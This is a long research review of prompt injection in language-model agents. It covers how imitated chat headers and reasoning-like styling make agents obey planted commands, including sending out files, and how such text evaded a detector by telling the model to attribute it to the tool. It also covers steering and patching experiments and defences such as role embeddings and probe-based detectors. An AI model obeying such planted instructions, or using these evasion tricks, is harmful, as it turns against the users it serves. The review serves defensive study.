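Mogford then used activation patching, which replaces hidden states from one run of a model with those from another. The styled and destyled prompts share the same opening, so the imitation reasoning begins at the same token position in both. Mogford ran the styled prompt but replaced the reasoning's hidden states at layers 8, 12 and 16 with those from the destyled run. The success rate fell from 0.75 to 0.25 and the replies stayed coherent, so this method was strong enough to change behaviour.

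Mogford then tested whether the role part of the hidden states caused the obedience. A probe with five roles uses only the differences between their scores, so its directions span four dimensions. The styled and destyled texts differed so little in those dimensions that replacing only that part would not have been a fair test. Mogford therefore enlarged the change and compared it with an equally large change in four random dimensions.

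The two changes reduced attack success by similar amounts (p = 0.6). A random disturbance as large as the full replacement also stopped as many attacks as the destyled hidden states did (p = 1.0). Mogford concludes that attacks fail when the hidden states leave the region typical of the styled text, wherever they end up. Patching could change behaviour, but these results don't show that role caused the change.

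With only 16 paired requests, a moderate effect specific to role could easily have gone undetected, so these p-values do not show that the effects were equal. If one method stopped every attack the other stopped, plus four more, an exact test would still give p = 0.125.

A more basic limitation of the test was that Mogford was trying to make successful attacks fail, which almost any damage to the model's processing can do. Such damage is less likely to make a refused attack succeed, because a disturbed model does not normally carry out a coherent sequence of harmful steps.

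### Two indirect clues

Mogford thinks two findings already mentioned tend to support the bystander view: about 95% of the difference between styled and destyled text lies outside the probe's role directions, and CoTness no longer predicts success within a single style.

The 95% figure is weaker evidence than it seems. Hidden states in models of this size typically contain a few thousand numbers, so four random dimensions would hold only about 0.1 to 0.2% of an arbitrary difference, measured by squared length, as is usual. If Mogford's figure uses that measure, the role directions hold about 5%, at least 25 times as much as expected by chance. Rewording therefore seems to affect the role directions unusually strongly. The size of a component is also a poor guide to its influence, since a small component may affect later layers more than a large one does.

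According to Ye, prediction is lost within one style because the test can reveal a relationship only when CoTness varies widely. Similarly, height predicts success at basketball much better in the general population than among professional players, nearly all of whom are tall. A real effect could therefore disappear from the data, but the claim about imitation reasoning still lacks evidence from texts of the same style.

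### Framing as an instrumental variable

Ye's main defence of the broader claim relies on the experiment with 212 framings, which varied only the text around the planted command. Ye describes the reasoning as a mix of an instrumental-variable approach and a randomised encouragement design, methods economists use when they cannot set a suspected cause directly.

Suppose a school wants to know whether tutoring raises exam marks. Comparing pupils who attend with those who don't would be misleading, because keen pupils may attend more and score higher. The school cannot force anyone to attend, but it can send a reminder letter to a randomly chosen half of the pupils. Say the half sent the letter has 60% attendance and an average mark of 56, compared with 20% and 52 for the other half.

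The letter raised the average mark by 4 points and attendance by 40 percentage points. If it did so only by persuading some pupils to attend, and put nobody off, then tutoring raised those pupils' marks by an average of 4 / 0.4 = 10 points. The letter is called the instrument, and the variation in attendance it creates is unrelated to how keen a pupil is.

The calculation works only if the letter affects marks solely through attendance, a condition economists call the exclusion restriction. If the letter also prompts pupils to revise at home, the school will credit tutoring with the benefits of revision. Choosing recipients at random does not prevent this, because the letter can still affect both attendance and revision.

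In the framing experiment, the framing corresponds to the letter, the perceived role to attendance, and obedience to the exam mark. The researchers chose the framings at random, and framings that declared a user raised Userness. The instrument therefore changed the suspected cause, at least as far as the probe could measure it. It is still unclear whether framing affects obedience only through perceived role.

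The causal conclusion depends on that assumption. If it held, any effect of framing on obedience would show that perceived role matters, even without a probe. Success rises with Userness, which fits the claim well but cannot establish the assumption.

Ye uses elimination to support the assumption that perceived role causes obedience. If Userness and obedience are correlated, then perceived role causes obedience, obedience causes perceived role, or something else causes both. Obedience can't have caused perceived role here, because the researchers measured Userness before the model replied.

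Ye argues that a common cause of the role signal and obedience would have to vary with real role tags when the text stays the same, because the probe learnt to detect that variation. A false declaration that text comes from a user would also have to trigger it, and it would have to influence obedience. Ye concludes that any realistic candidate is either the role itself or a component of it.

### Other routes from framing to obedience

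The elimination assumes that one thing inside the model produces both the Userness reading and the obedience, but two separate signals could produce them. A header naming the user might raise an internal role signal that the probe detects but no later layer uses. The same header might also raise a signal that a new request begins here, and this second signal might make the agent act. Userness would then predict obedience because the header's framing affects both, and that framing does not have to vary with real tags.

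One such route is salience, since a command that stands out from the article is harder to overlook. Headers borrowed from other models' chat formats can help test this, because a user header and a tool header from the same format separate the command from the article about equally well. If obedience differs between the two headers, salience is unlikely to explain the difference.

Even with matched headers, the command may still read more like an instruction after a user header. In conversations, text after a user header is usually a request, while text after a tool header is usually data. The model could have learnt to act on text that follows a user header without representing who wrote it.

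Whether this counts as a rival explanation depends on what "role" means. If the role includes everything a user tag indicates, then a signal that a request has begun is part of the role, and Ye is right. But Ye's claim is then weaker than saying that the model mistakes a web page for its user. The remedy might also differ, because a model that treats text as a request without attributing it to anyone may need different training from one that attributes it to the wrong person.

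The paper's regression canntest whether user declarations affect obedience only through the measured role signal (the exclusion restriction). User declarations had an advantage even at equal Userness, but this could be because they also affect obedience in another way or because the probe measures the role signal imperfectly.

A better test would compare different kinds of framing. If framing works only through perceived role, a plain statement and a borrowed header that shift perceived role equally should increase obedience equally. Economists call this an overidentification test, which checks whether several instruments give the same estimate. If headers and plain statements had the same Userness but headers produced twice as much obedience, either headers would also affect obedience in some other way or the probe would be mismeasuring one of the two. Ye and colleagues report a gradient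 and a logistic regression, neither of which makes this comparison.

The argument is weaker for imitation reasoning, where the tests change the role signal by changing the text's style. Ye accepts that destyling changes many things at once and that other explanations are harder to exclude. But in the paper, Ye and colleagues present the fall in CoTness after destyling as confirmation that role confusion is the causal mechanism.

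### Adding the effect of a user declaration

Participants in the July 2026 cohort of CAMBRIA, a programme hosted by the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, ran a more direct test. They gave gpt-oss-20b the same kind of task as in the framing experiment, with a planted command to send out a file, and prepared two versions of the web page. In one version, a plain-text header from another model's chat format labelled the command as coming from a user, and in the other, a header labelled it as coming from a tool.

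The team recorded the hidden states of the command's tokens at layer 11, averaged them for each version, and subtracted the tool average from the user average. Because the command was identical in both versions, the meaning of its words largely cancelled out, leaving the difference that the two headers made to how the model processed the command.

The team then added this vector at layer 11 while the agent processed the version with the tool header. They measured the effect on Userness with a role probe at layer 14 and let the agent continue as usual to see whether it sent the file. As they increased the vector's strength, the success rate rose steadily from nearly 0 to nearly 80%. Subtracting the vector from the version with the user header brought the success rate down to nearly 0.

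Each strength had 50 trials, so a rate of 80% has a 95% confidence interval of about 67 to 89%. As a control, the team added a random vector in 20 trials at each strength, and it did not produce the same increase. Twenty trials is few, but enough to distinguish a very low rate from 80%, since even a true rate of 14% would produce at least one success about 95% of the time.

A single random vector may still be unrepresentative. *CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026), a Microsoft study of steering as a defence against injections, compared random vectors of equal size and found attack success rates from 0 to 47.7%. However, none of these vectors raised attack success. The increase in the CAMBRIA experiment is therefore stronger evidence than the decrease, which a disruptive vector might have produced even if it were unrelated to role.

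### What the added vector establishes

The CAMBRIA result shows that steering can change obedience in gpt-oss-20b, although Mogford's steering had no effect on it. The CAMBRIA team suggests two reasons for the earlier failure. A probe's direction is chosen to predict a role, so it may be poor at changing behaviour. Style may also be too varied to lie along a single direction.

In the main test, the agent often obeyed a command once its hidden states resembled those that follow a user header, even though the actual header was always "tool". Obedience therefore doesn't depend on later steps looking back at a user header. The effect that a user header has on the command's hidden states is enough to produce obedience, so it is hard to argue that this effect as a whole merely accompanies the real cause.

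It is less clear that perceived role causes the effect. The vector contains every average difference in how the model represents the command under the two headers, so if a user header also makes the command more noticeable, or marks it as the start of a new request, the vector includes those differences too. The experiment therefore has the same weakness as the instrumental-variable argument, although it locates the effect inside the model.

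The rise in Userness doesn't remove this weakness. The vector came from two texts that differ in Userness, so adding it should raise Userness at a layer just above, whatever else the vector contained. The team also regarded that rise as expected. Userness was already close to 1 when the vector was less than half the size of the hidden states, but adding a vector of that size is still a large change and could create internal states that no ordinary text produces.

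A sharper test would split the vector into the part that lies within the probe's role directions and the remainder, then add each separately at the same strength. If only the role part increased obedience, this would strongly support the narrower claim. If only the remainder did, the model would not be acting on the probe's directions, although the remainder might still include the real role representation.

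The experiment also covered only one model and one kind of command, and there was no equivalent experiment for imitation reasoning. The CAMBRIA team did not try to build a CoTness vector from tags, and expected one to have little effect because style outweighs the tag for reasoning. A vector built from styled and destyled texts would include all the other changes that rewording makes. The causal evidence from steering therefore supports the account of commands that claim to come from the user, but does not bear on the account of text that resembles the model's own reasoning.

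### Separating the role direction from the rest

Yu and colleagues made a split of this kind on Qwen-2.5-7B, although the behaviour they measured was tool choice. They computed a role direction by taking the average hidden state for commands that the user had asked the model to execute and subtracting the average for commands supplied as material. They then took 100 pairs of prompts, one asking for the weather and the other for a calculation, and transferred hidden states from the weather prompt to the calculation prompt.

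If *h* is the hidden state for the calculation and *h*<sup>D</sup> the one for the weather, the patch along the role direction is

*h*′ = *h* + *P*(*h*<sup>D</sup> − *h*),

where *P* keeps only the component along the role direction. As a small example, let *h* be (2, 5) and *h*<sup>D</sup> be (6, 1), with the first number as the role direction. The role patch gives (6, 5), and the complementary patch, which transfers everything else, gives (2, 1). The table shows how often each patch made the model choose the weather tool.

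| Layer | Whole hidden state | Role direction only | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 12 and 16 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 18 | 100% | 82% | 4% |
| 20 | 100% | 96% | 6% |
| 22 | 100% | 98% | 7% |

A probe could already read the role at layers where none of these patches changed the choice. This confirms that researchers cannot work out where to intervene just by finding where the signal is readable. From layer 18 onwards, changing the hidden state along one direction had nearly the same effect as replacing it entirely. That is a far more specific intervention than anything Mogford achieved.

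Both prompts in each pair are genuine requests from the user, so a pure role direction should not distinguish a request for the weather from a request for a calculation. One explanation is that the direction also reflects what the model is about to do. The researchers computed it at the last token before the model acts, where a command to execute and a command to summarise differ in the action they lead to as well as in role. Yu and colleagues say the test shows sensitivity along the direction but doesn't establish how the model uses the direction in an unmodified decision.

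The role direction was less effective against more realistic attacks. The researchers tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents complete tasks with simulated tools while exposed to instructions planted to divert them. In the Slack tasks, weakening Qwen's hidden states along the role direction left the attack success rate close to the original 34.6%. Weakening them along a different direction, computed from successful and failed attacks, lowered the rate to 21.2%. In Llama-3.1-8B, the rate fell from 32.5% to 31.6% with the role direction and to 19.5% with the direction based on attack outcomes.

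This is evidence against one role direction controlling obedience everywhere, but it doesn't rule out role having some influence. On a simpler set of attacks, weakening the role direction reduced the success rate of attacks on Qwen from 46% to 26% without harming its performance on ordinary tasks. The directions based on outcomes also transferred poorly. For example, one learnt from Slack attacks helped much less when the attack came through the agent's stored memory. A direction can therefore fail in a new setting for reasons unrelated to whether it represents role.

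### The same test on two models

Russinovich compares models, which the CAMBRIA experiment does not do. The study includes a role direction that runs from tool to user, and a behavioural direction computed from cases in which a model did or did not follow a planted instruction. Steering along the role direction alone changed attack success on gpt-oss-20b, but steering of matched strength along the same direction had no effect on Qwen3-30B.

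This null result for the role direction is more informative than Mogford's because the positive control showed that steering could change the model's behaviour. Pushing the same Qwen model's hidden states along the behavioural direction towards obedience, the reverse of the defence, raised attack success by 14 percentage points (p = 0.0015). Applying the defence as intended reduced successful attacks on AgentDojo from 48.9% to 7.2%.

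The probe's readings also differed between the models. On gpt-oss-20b, successful attacks had higher Userness than blocked ones at all 12 layers Russinovich examined, which agrees with the original paper. Yet in 96% of samples, the probe rated the planted text as more like tool text than the legitimate record beside it was, so the planted text did not stand out as the user's. On Qwen3-30B, Userness did not predict which attacks succeeded.

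Qwen3-30B was also one of the four models in which Ye and colleagues found high Userness for user-style text in tool tags. Together, the two studies suggest that a model can internally assign text the wrong role without that error determining whether it obeys the text. The comparison is loose, because one study used whole chat messages and the other used instructions embedded in records and web pages. Russinovich notes that the role readings depend on the texts and framings used, and calls them a model-specific correlate.

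The study found another direction that separated attacks cleanly and appeared to represent a prohibition. Steering along it barely changed attack success, which stayed at about 30%. Russinovich interprets the direction as a trace of the model's decision rather than a cause of it.

For Qwen3-30B, the evidence is against the narrower claim, at least for the direction and strength tested. The broader claim could still hold if the model represents the speaker's role in some other form, but to support it, researchers would need a way to identify that form other than looking for whatever changes obedience. The positive result for gpt-oss-20b does not settle the question for other models, especially since Edelman and colleagues find that models rely on different mixtures of cues to work out who is speaking. Russinovich's study covered three more models but could not extend the comparison to them.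 It did not measure the link between role and obedience in Llama-3.1-8B, or in Gemma 4 31B on the relevant attacks. GLM-4.5-Air obeyed too few of the planted instructions in that test for the result to be conclusive.

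## Which cues different models use to tell who said what

Cues other than writing style must also mislead models about who is speaking. In the experiment with 212 framings, the planted command was always worded the same, but its Userness depended on the text before it. That text was sometimes just a message header from another model's chat format.

Edelman and colleagues distinguish two kinds of cue. A content cue is the style or meaning of a message. For example, a short request probably comes from a user, and a block of structured data probably comes from a tool. A structure cue is a sign of where a message begins and who sent it, such as a marker followed by the name of a role. Both genuine markers and ordinary text that resembles them are structure cues.

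### A simple rule that training need not produce

A model could identify every speaker correctly by finding the latest genuine marker and reading the role name after it. Only the software can insert the marker, so the text's style and any imitated headers would not change the result.

Edelman and colleagues prove that a model with only two layers can follow this rule. In the first layer, each token takes in information from the token just before it, and so registers whether it follows a marker. In the second layer, the model draws on whichever earlier token has the highest score. For token number *j*, the score is

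score(*j*) = κ*j* + β(*n* + *g* + η*f*).

Here *n* is 1 if the token is the role name "user" or "tool", *g* is 1 if a genuine marker comes just before it, and *f* is 1 if an imitated marker does. Otherwise each is 0. The term κ*j* favours later tokens, but β is large enough that a role name after a marker outweighs any difference in position. The number η, between 0 and 1, sets how much an imitated marker counts.

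Suppose κ is 1, β is 200, and a genuine header has the role name "tool" at token 10, while an imitated header in the tool's text has "user" at token 50. If η is 0, the genuine header scores 10 + 200 × 2 = 410 and the imitation scores 50 + 200 × 1 = 250, so the model reads "tool". If η is 1, the imitation's score rises to 50 + 200 × 2 = 450, so the model reads "user".

In a conversation without imitated markers, *f* is always 0, so η has no effect on what the model computes. Training on ordinary conversations therefore does not favour the safe value of η. A rule based on content instead of markers also does well in training, because style and role normally agree. The three rules differ only when a cue is misleading.

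| Rule | Ordinary conversation | Misleading content | Imitated markers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge by content | Right | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| Read the role after any marker, real or imitated | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Read the role after a genuine marker only | Right | Right | Right | Right |

The proof shows which rules a small model can represent, but it doesn't show which one training will select. A real model can also combine these rules, giving some weight to both content and structure.

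### Asking models who sent a message

To find out which cues existing models use, Edelman and colleagues gave a model a conversation, chose a few words that appeared only once, and asked the model whether the message containing them was a tool result. They compared the model's scores for "Yes" and "No" with the correct answer.

To test misleading content, the researchers merged several consecutive messages from real conversations between users and agents into one. A user's request could then sit in the middle of a tool message, with no marker of its own, and the model was asked about that request. The setup resembles the four-model style test, but the evidence is the model's answer rather than a probe's reading.

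The other version tested misleading structure. The researchers filled every message with random web text, so the wording did not indicate the sender. They then added imitated markers. For each model, they tried several imitations and kept the most effective one.

Models differed in which cue misled them more. Gemini 3.6 Flash hardly ever made errors because of misleading content, but it did because of imitated markers. GPT-5.4 made more errors from content than from markers. Style therefore does not override the genuine marker in every model, though the four open models that Ye and colleagues probed might have suggested that it does.

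The comparison between the two weaknesses is rough because the researchers selected the best imitation for each model when measuring structure, which raises the error rate, but made no such selection for content. The results also changed with the wording of the question, so Edelman and colleagues caution that the trade-off between the weaknesses is less firm than it looks. They add that a model may use different cues in different contexts.

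Each test sets one misleading cue, either content or imitated structure, against the genuine marker, and neither test sets the two misleading cues against each other. A model can therefore fail both tests, and Qwen3.5-27B answered wrongly every time in both.

### Comparing planted requests with real ones

When Edelman and colleagues imitated both kinds of cue at once, current commercial models often treated text in tool output as if the user had written it. An ordinary attack success rate would understate this effect, because a model may refuse a planted request for reasons unrelated to its source. For example, if a model would refuse to forward a security code even when its user asked, its refusal of the same request in a web page doesn't show that it recognised where the request came from.

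The researchers therefore measured how often each model carried out the same requests when the user really made them. They tested each model on more than 100 random pairs of a user's task and a planted task, using the workspace tasks in AgentDojo. In the control condition, the user asked for the second task once the first was finished. The normalised rate is the success rate of planted requests divided by the control rate.

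| Model | Request planted in tool output | User really asks | Normalised rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 22.0% | 34.8% | 63.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.2% | 65.5% | 65.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.7% | 66.6% | 92.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.8% | 49.8% | 96.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.2% | 46.9% | 96.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.7% | 28.6% | 103.6% |

Normalising reverses some comparisons. Planted requests succeeded less often with Opus 5 than with Sonnet 5, but Opus 5 also refused more of its user's requests, and it was no more reluctant when the request came from a tool. Sonnet 5 carried out about a third fewer requests when they were planted than when the user made them, so the real source made some difference to it. Opus 5's ratio is above 100%, but the excess is within the margin of error.

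A model could carry out different tasks in the two conditions and still have the same average, so a ratio near 100% doesn't prove that it treats each planted request exactly as it would treat the user's. The researchers reduced this problem in a second test by drawing the user's task and the planted task from the same pool of 24 everyday tasks. Five of the six models carried out the planted task at least 98.5% of the time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so 72.5% of the time. Gemini did not show this partial resistance on AgentDojo, where its ratio was 96.3%.

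Both tests let the planted text reach the model unaltered. AgentDojo's standard software instead escapes certain characters, rewriting them so that they cannot be mistaken for formatting. With that software, the attack failed on Opus 5 but still reached a ratio of 86.6% on GPT-5.4. With a different output format that also escapes characters, the ratios were 83.6% on Opus 5 and 82.6% on GPT-5.4. Protection that depends on a tool's output format is therefore unreliable.

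### What training against one cue leaves behind

Imitating both cues still works even though developers train models to resist injections. Edelman and colleagues looked for an explanation in a small-scale version of chat-model training.

The model had two layers, and its conversations consisted of random tokens. The tokens in user messages and tool messages came from different distributions. The model had to reply with tokens from one distribution after a user message and from another after a tool message, so its reply showed which role it had assigned to the previous message.

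Training had three stages. The first simulated pretraining, with no separators between messages in 90% of the texts, and role names and markers made of ordinary tokens in the other 10%. The second simulated instruction tuning, with genuine markers on every message. The third was training against misleading content. In half of its texts, user or tool messages contained tokens typical of the other role, but the correct reply still depended on the true role.

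| Test | After instruction tuning | After training against misleading content |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | Right | Right |
| Misleading content | Wrong | Right |
| Imitated markers | Right | Wrong |
| Both | Wrong | Mostly wrong |

Before the third stage, the model identified who was speaking mainly from the tokens inside the preceding message. Afterwards, it used the role name after the latest marker but did not distinguish genuine markers from imitations. The training texts had made content an unreliable cue, but those in the last two stages never contained an imitated marker, so they did not train the model to tell the two kinds apart.

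The first stage probably contributed, because markers made of ordinary tokens were always accurate there and the model could learn to rely on them. How far the result applies to real models may depend on how much text of this kind their pretraining data contains.

The researchers then fine-tuned two copies of Qwen3.5-27B to identify who sent a message. One copy learned from examples of misleading content and the other from examples of imitated markers. The table gives their accuracy on kinds of deception left out of training.

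| Test | Before fine-tuning | Trained on misleading content | Trained on imitated markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Misleading content | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Imitation of Qwen's own markers | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Imitations of other markers | 0% | 36.2% | 100% |

Training on one cue did little to fix the weakness on the other. Unlike the miniature model, Qwen could not show increased reliance on structure, because imitated markers already misled it every time. If anything, training on content helped slightly with unfamiliar marker formats.

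The last column is more encouraging, because the copy trained on imitated markers resisted an imitation of Qwen's own format that it had never seen in training. A large model can therefore learn to distinguish special tokens from text that resembles them. However, neither copy was trained on both kinds of example, and the test used a direct question, not a task with tools. Edelman and colleagues accept that training on such examples may let future models overcome these attacks, but they expect the solution to be brittle because each new example eliminates only some of the wrong rules a model could learn.

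### When only the label changes

Despite these failures, genuine role labels can have a large influence when the wording stays the same. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) investigated why models that catch errors in other people's text often miss the same errors in their own reasoning.

The researchers inserted a false statement, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's reasoning. They kept only the tasks in which the model carried on without correcting it, then told the model to audit its reasoning. In the baseline condition, the false statement appeared only in the reasoning. In the other conditions, a second copy appeared in a user message, a calculator's output or a block named "memory" in a system message. A software check confirmed that the copies were identical. A judge model counted a correction only if the reply identified and rejected the false statement.

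The study covered 12 combinations of model and problem type, with 30 tasks in each. The correction rate rose significantly in 10 of them, by 23 to 93 percentage points for the most effective label. The table gives a selection.

| Model and problem | Baseline | User message | Tool output | System "memory" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, arithmetic | 16.7% | +26.7 | +26.7 | +53.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, arithmetic | 0.0% | +60.0 | +3.3 | +86.7 |
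| Llama-3.3-70B, ordering puzzles | 0.0% | +93.3 | +26.7 | +76.7 |
| GPT-4o, arithmetic | 40.0% | +50.0 | +46.7 | +43.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, arithmetic | 53.3% | +40.0 | +36.7 | +40.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b, arithmetic | 76.7% | +16.7 | +3.3 | +16.7 |

The increases for gpt-oss-20b were not significant, and its high baseline left little room for improvement.

To check whether a second copy helps simply by drawing attention to the error, Chen and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-72B a second copy inside its own reasoning, in the same position as the memory block. The correction rate rose by only 6.7 points (p = 0.26), leaving a difference of 46.7 points between the two placements.

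The block's name accounts for part of that difference. When the researchers kept the system message but changed the name from "memory" to a nonsense word, the rate fell from 70% to 30%, compared with 33 to 40% for simple brackets or tags with no new role. Other meaningful names, such as "retrieved" and "note", gave 50 to 63%. For this model, then, the system role added nothing measurable unless the block also had a meaningful name, which states what the text is. The user message is better evidence for the effect of the role itself because it has no descriptive name, although it also puts the false statement in a separate message.

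The label mainly affected whether the model pointed out the error. Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B already gave the right final answer in 77% and 70% of baseline cases, usually by silently solving the problem again, and none of the labels changed those rates significantly.

A reverse test measured how often the model adopted a false statement in a task it had previously solved. Qwen2.5-72B adopted the statement 83% of the time when it appeared in the model's own reasoning, but at most 3.3% of the time when it came from an outside role. This fits the earlier evidence that models give unusual weight to their own reasoning. However, simply instructing the model to treat the memory block as true without checking it raised adoption from 3.3% to 70%.

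Chen and colleagues also looked for the effect inside Qwen2.5-72B. For each of the 30 tasks in each of the five conditions, they took a vector of 8,192 numbers from the final layer. They then trained a linear probe on these vectors to predict whether the model would correct the error. The probe was right 57.3% of the time, the same as always guessing the more common outcome.

This null result is weak evidence about how the model represents roles. Predicting a correction whenever the copy was in the memory block would have been right about 65% of the time, so the probe missed even the part of the outcome that the condition predicts. It had only 150 examples, and each list averaged over the tokens in the final part of the prompt, which could have hidden a signal at particular tokens. The researchers leave the internal mechanism open.

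### Position, role and label in open models

Laddha and colleagues separated the effect of a message's actual role from the effect of a written label. They put a developer's instruction either in the real system message or in a user message, with a line of text calling it the operator's policy. This instruction competed with another from the user, a tool or a saved note. They tested 14 open models, most of them both with and without reasoning, for a total of 26 settings.

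In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, models were less likely to follow the instruction over a competing one when it was in the real system message than when it was in the labelled copy. This held in all 26 settings, by 6 to 49 percentage points. It may be because the chat formats also put tool descriptions in the system or developer message, so the real instruction sat beside them, while the labelled copy came after. The disadvantage did not appear in any setting for formatting tasks, which had no such tools.

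For gpt-oss, the real role raised the instruction's success rate in the other tasks, by 11 to 14 points in formatting and by 19 to 26 points in tasks about the order of steps or whether to refuse an action. The same marker can therefore help or hurt within one model, depending on the task.

Without reasoning, Qwen3-14B relied almost entirely on the order of conflicting instructions, while gpt-oss-20b gave real weight to their source. When the user and a tool gave conflicting instructions in balanced order, Qwen3-14B followed the user in 53% of the replies that followed either, close to the 50% expected if it had ignored the source. gpt-oss-20b followed the user in 77%. In conflicts between sources other than the developer, Qwen3-14B followed the later instruction 89% of the time and gpt-oss-20b 58%.

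Predictions of larger conflicts support the same conclusion. The researchers fitted statistical models to conflicts between two instructions and used them to predict conflicts among three or five. Giving each source its own strength, in addition to the effect of position, improved the predictions for both gpt-oss models and in 10 of 14 settings for Qwen 3.5, but in only 3 of 10 for Qwen 3.

Reasoning helped models use explicit labels. When every instruction carried a priority number and the prompt said that the lower number took precedence, Qwen3.5-122B followed the rule in 76% of replies without reasoning and 95% with it, excluding replies that followed neither instruction. When those replies were included, no model reliably kept even two priority levels in order in 95% of replies.

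The model families differ in training, chat format and the software that ran them, so the study cannot establish why they use different cues. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to rank the developer above the user, which is one plausible reason it gives weight to roles.

### Marking every token

Several remedies mark every token with its role instead of marking only the start of each message. The software assigns the mark, so an attacker cannot change it. Altered position numbering marks tokens indirectly, and role vectors mark them more directly.

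Each token enters the model as a list of numbers called an embedding, which is normally the same wherever the token appears. In *Instructional Segment Embedding*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) added a second list of numbers, or vector, to each embedding, using different vectors for system text, user text, outside data and the model's output. If "compost" has the embedding (0.2, −1.1) and the vector for outside data is (0.5, 0.1), the word enters the model as (0.7, −1.0) when it comes from a web page. The model learns the role vectors during fine-tuning.

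The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 13B and measured how often it resisted planted instructions to print a certain word. Without attacks in the training data, average resistance was 50.6% with special markers alone and 66.4% with role vectors. With attacks in the training data, role vectors raised resistance from 99.2% to 99.8% against similar attacks, and from 82.9% to 90.3% when the planted text appeared in new places. The quality of the model's ordinary answers hardly changed.

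Although Edelman and colleagues list role vectors among the remedies not tested against imitated special tokens, Wu and colleagues tested role vectors against a similar attack, a plain-text imitation of the labels that separate turns. Without attacks in the training data, role vectors raised resistance to this imitation from 7.2% to 40.4%, but it still succeeded more than half the time.

In *ASIDE*, Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) used a fixed change instead of a learned one, rotating the embeddings of all data tokens by 90 degrees. The rotation turns each pair of numbers (*x*, *y*) in an embedding into (−*y*, *x*), so a pair that is (0.2, −1.1) when "compost" appears in an instruction becomes (1.1, 0.2) when the word appears in a web page. They then fine-tuned the models on ordinary instructions, with no attacks.

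They measured separation by placing an unrelated instruction in either the instruction part or the data part of the input. A model scores well if it carries out the instruction when it is in the instruction part but not when it is in the data part. The rotation raised the score by 12.3 (Llama 2 7B) to 44.1 (Mistral 7B) percentage points compared with ordinary fine-tuning that used special markers and an explanatory prompt. The next table gives average attack success rates for six models on two sets of indirect injections, BIPIA and Structured Query.

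| Test | Special markers and prompt | Rotation |
|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, text | 14.7% | 4.9% |
| BIPIA, code | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| Structured Query, usual placement | 45.6% | 28.1% |
| Structured Query, new placement | 45% | 36% |

Zverev and colleagues also retested role vectors and found little consistent benefit. Average attack rates were within two points of the baseline on all four tests, which conflicts with the gains that Wu and colleagues reported. The two studies fine-tuned Llama 2 13B on different cleaned versions of the same instruction dataset, and the reason for the conflict is unclear. Linear probes on Llama 3.1 8B offer one clue. With role vectors, the probes separated instructions from data perfectly at the first layer, but in later layers they did about as well as with ordinary markers. With the rotation, the separation was also perfect at the first layer and remained the clearest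 throughout.

Attacks still succeeded despite a clear internal distinction. On Structured Query with the usual placement, the rotation lowered the attack success rate for Llama 3.1 8B only from 43.3% to 41.3%. Marking a token reliably shows its role, but the model must also learn to use that information.

Switching the planted instruction's tokens from data embeddings to instruction embeddings, with everything else unchanged, almost doubled the rate at which the model followed the instruction. This is a cleaner causal test than steering because the model had learned in training to use both kinds of embedding. It shows that the added mark affects behaviour in models built to have one, but not that ordinary models use an equivalent signal.

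The Structured Query attacks include imitated turn labels, but the main results combine all the attack types, so they don't show how well the rotation resists imitated structure. The study also covered only single exchanges with two kinds of text. An agent's conversation has more roles and many turns, and the software would have to decide which of them count as instructions.

A more thorough redesign gives each role its own stream of text, so words from a web page never enter the same sequence as the user's. Edelman and colleagues describe one such system, from *Multi-stream LLMs* (2026) by Guinan Su and colleagues. It reportedly resisted injections better, but it too was not tested against imitations of special tokens.

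## Role probes as detectors of injected instructions

A detector flags planted instructions in the input, ideally before the model acts. It doesn't require changing and retraining the model, as marking every token with its role does. Ye and colleagues left open whether role probes could serve as such detectors, but suggested looking for a mismatch between the role a passage is supposed to have and the role the probe measures.

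### The mismatch rule

The software that assembles a model's input inserts the role tags, so it can record the true role of every passage. If a passage came from a tool but a probe gives it high Userness, the software can flag it. In the composting example, the whole page should score high on Toolness. If one sentence scores 90% on Userness instead, the software can stop the agent or delete the sentence before the agent acts.

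Most injection classifiers learn from examples of attacks, but training a role probe requires only text whose role is known. The probe should therefore detect new attacks too, provided the model represents the injected text as user text.

The rule works only if the probe makes the same mistake as the model. A probe that always recovered the true tag would classify the planted sentence as tool text and never flag it, even when the agent obeyed it.

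Harmless text can also trigger the rule. Ordinary chat messages kept a high Userness even inside tool tags, and web pages contain forum questions and chat logs. A detector built directly on Ye and colleagues' probes might therefore flag any page that quotes a conversation.

### Asking the model who sent a passage

Edelman and colleagues first tried a detector with no probe, quoting part of an earlier message and asking the model who had sent it. In 1,000 conversations per condition, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B never misattributed a clean tool output but misattributed part of every output that contained an injection.

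When the planted text also included an instruction to attribute everything to the tool, the method's detection rate fell to 0% for Gemma and 25% for Qwen. Asking about every passage also takes a lot of extra computation. A role probe caught every injection in both versions of the test because it uses the model's hidden states rather than its answer.

### Probes trained on random tokens

To train these probes, Edelman and colleagues generated conversations in each model's chat format but filled the messages with tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary, so the training data contained no attacks or meaningful sentences. The messages had a median length of 40 tokens and alternated between roles. Each probe learnt to distinguish tokens in tool messages from those in user or assistant messages, using hidden states from all layers at once.

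In use, the probe scores a tool message by its most suspicious token. Suppose a page has 2,000 tokens, of which 20 belong to a planted command. If the command's tokens score 0.9 for looking unlike tool text and the others score 0.02, the average is about 0.03, but the maximum is 0.9. An attacker therefore can't hide a command by adding harmless text. However, every extra token adds another chance of a false alarm.

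For both models, the probes detected more than 99% of the attacks at a threshold that produced no false alarms on 2,156 clean examples. These were 128 runs of AgentDojo, 1,516 runs of the researchers' own tool tasks and 512 other agent conversations. Even if they were a random sample of real use, this result would be compatible with a true false-alarm rate of about 0.14%. The threshold also comes from the test data, so performance at a threshold fixed in advance could be somewhat worse.

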